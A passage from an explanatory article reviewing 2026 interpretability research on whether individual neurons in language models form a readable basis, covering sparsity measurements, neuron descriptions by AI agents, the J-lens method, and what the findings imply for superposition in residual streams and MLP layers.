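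The companion paper relies less on such judgements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Tom McGrath, who solved the two-feature toy model in 2022, is a co-author. The researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts on every token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another model, given these descriptions, was 95% accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with any given neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is more impressive. The researchers accept that some neurons are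 polysemantic, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many per token. Even if individual neurons are easy to interpret, an explanation of a single prediction would therefore be longer for the larger model.

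Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty, and their advantage over neurons may be smaller than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and they use neurons to trace circuits. The earlier comparison on Pythia-70M had strongly favoured autoencoders.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic judged neurons by what they add to the model as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. To read such outputs, they used the J-lens, a method Anthropic developed for finding the concepts a model represents in its intermediate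 layers. It measures how small changes to an activation affect what follows, averaged over many positions in text. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered models about as well as trained methods did.

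Whether all this contradicts superposition depends on the layer. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, so readable neurons alone don't rule it out.

Readable neurons are evidence *for* superposition in the residual stream. Anthropic's 2021 paper pointed out that neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, and in Llama-3.1-8B the ratio is 112 to 1. Unless nearly all of these neurons duplicate one another, their output vectors must overlap, and the stream carries more separate signals than it has dimensions.

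Within the MLP layers, the new findings do conflict with the theory. In the 50-neuron network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim analyzed, each neuron served 10 to 12 unrelated features and contributed to all their outputs whenever it was active. If language models computed this way, Shone and Dunlap should have found mixed outputs almost everywhere. But the J-lens might miss a contribution spread thinly over a dozen concepts, and the audits of activations exclude weak activity, which is where interference would appear. Running the same tests on the 50-neuron network, whose code is known, would show whether they can detect this kind of superposition.
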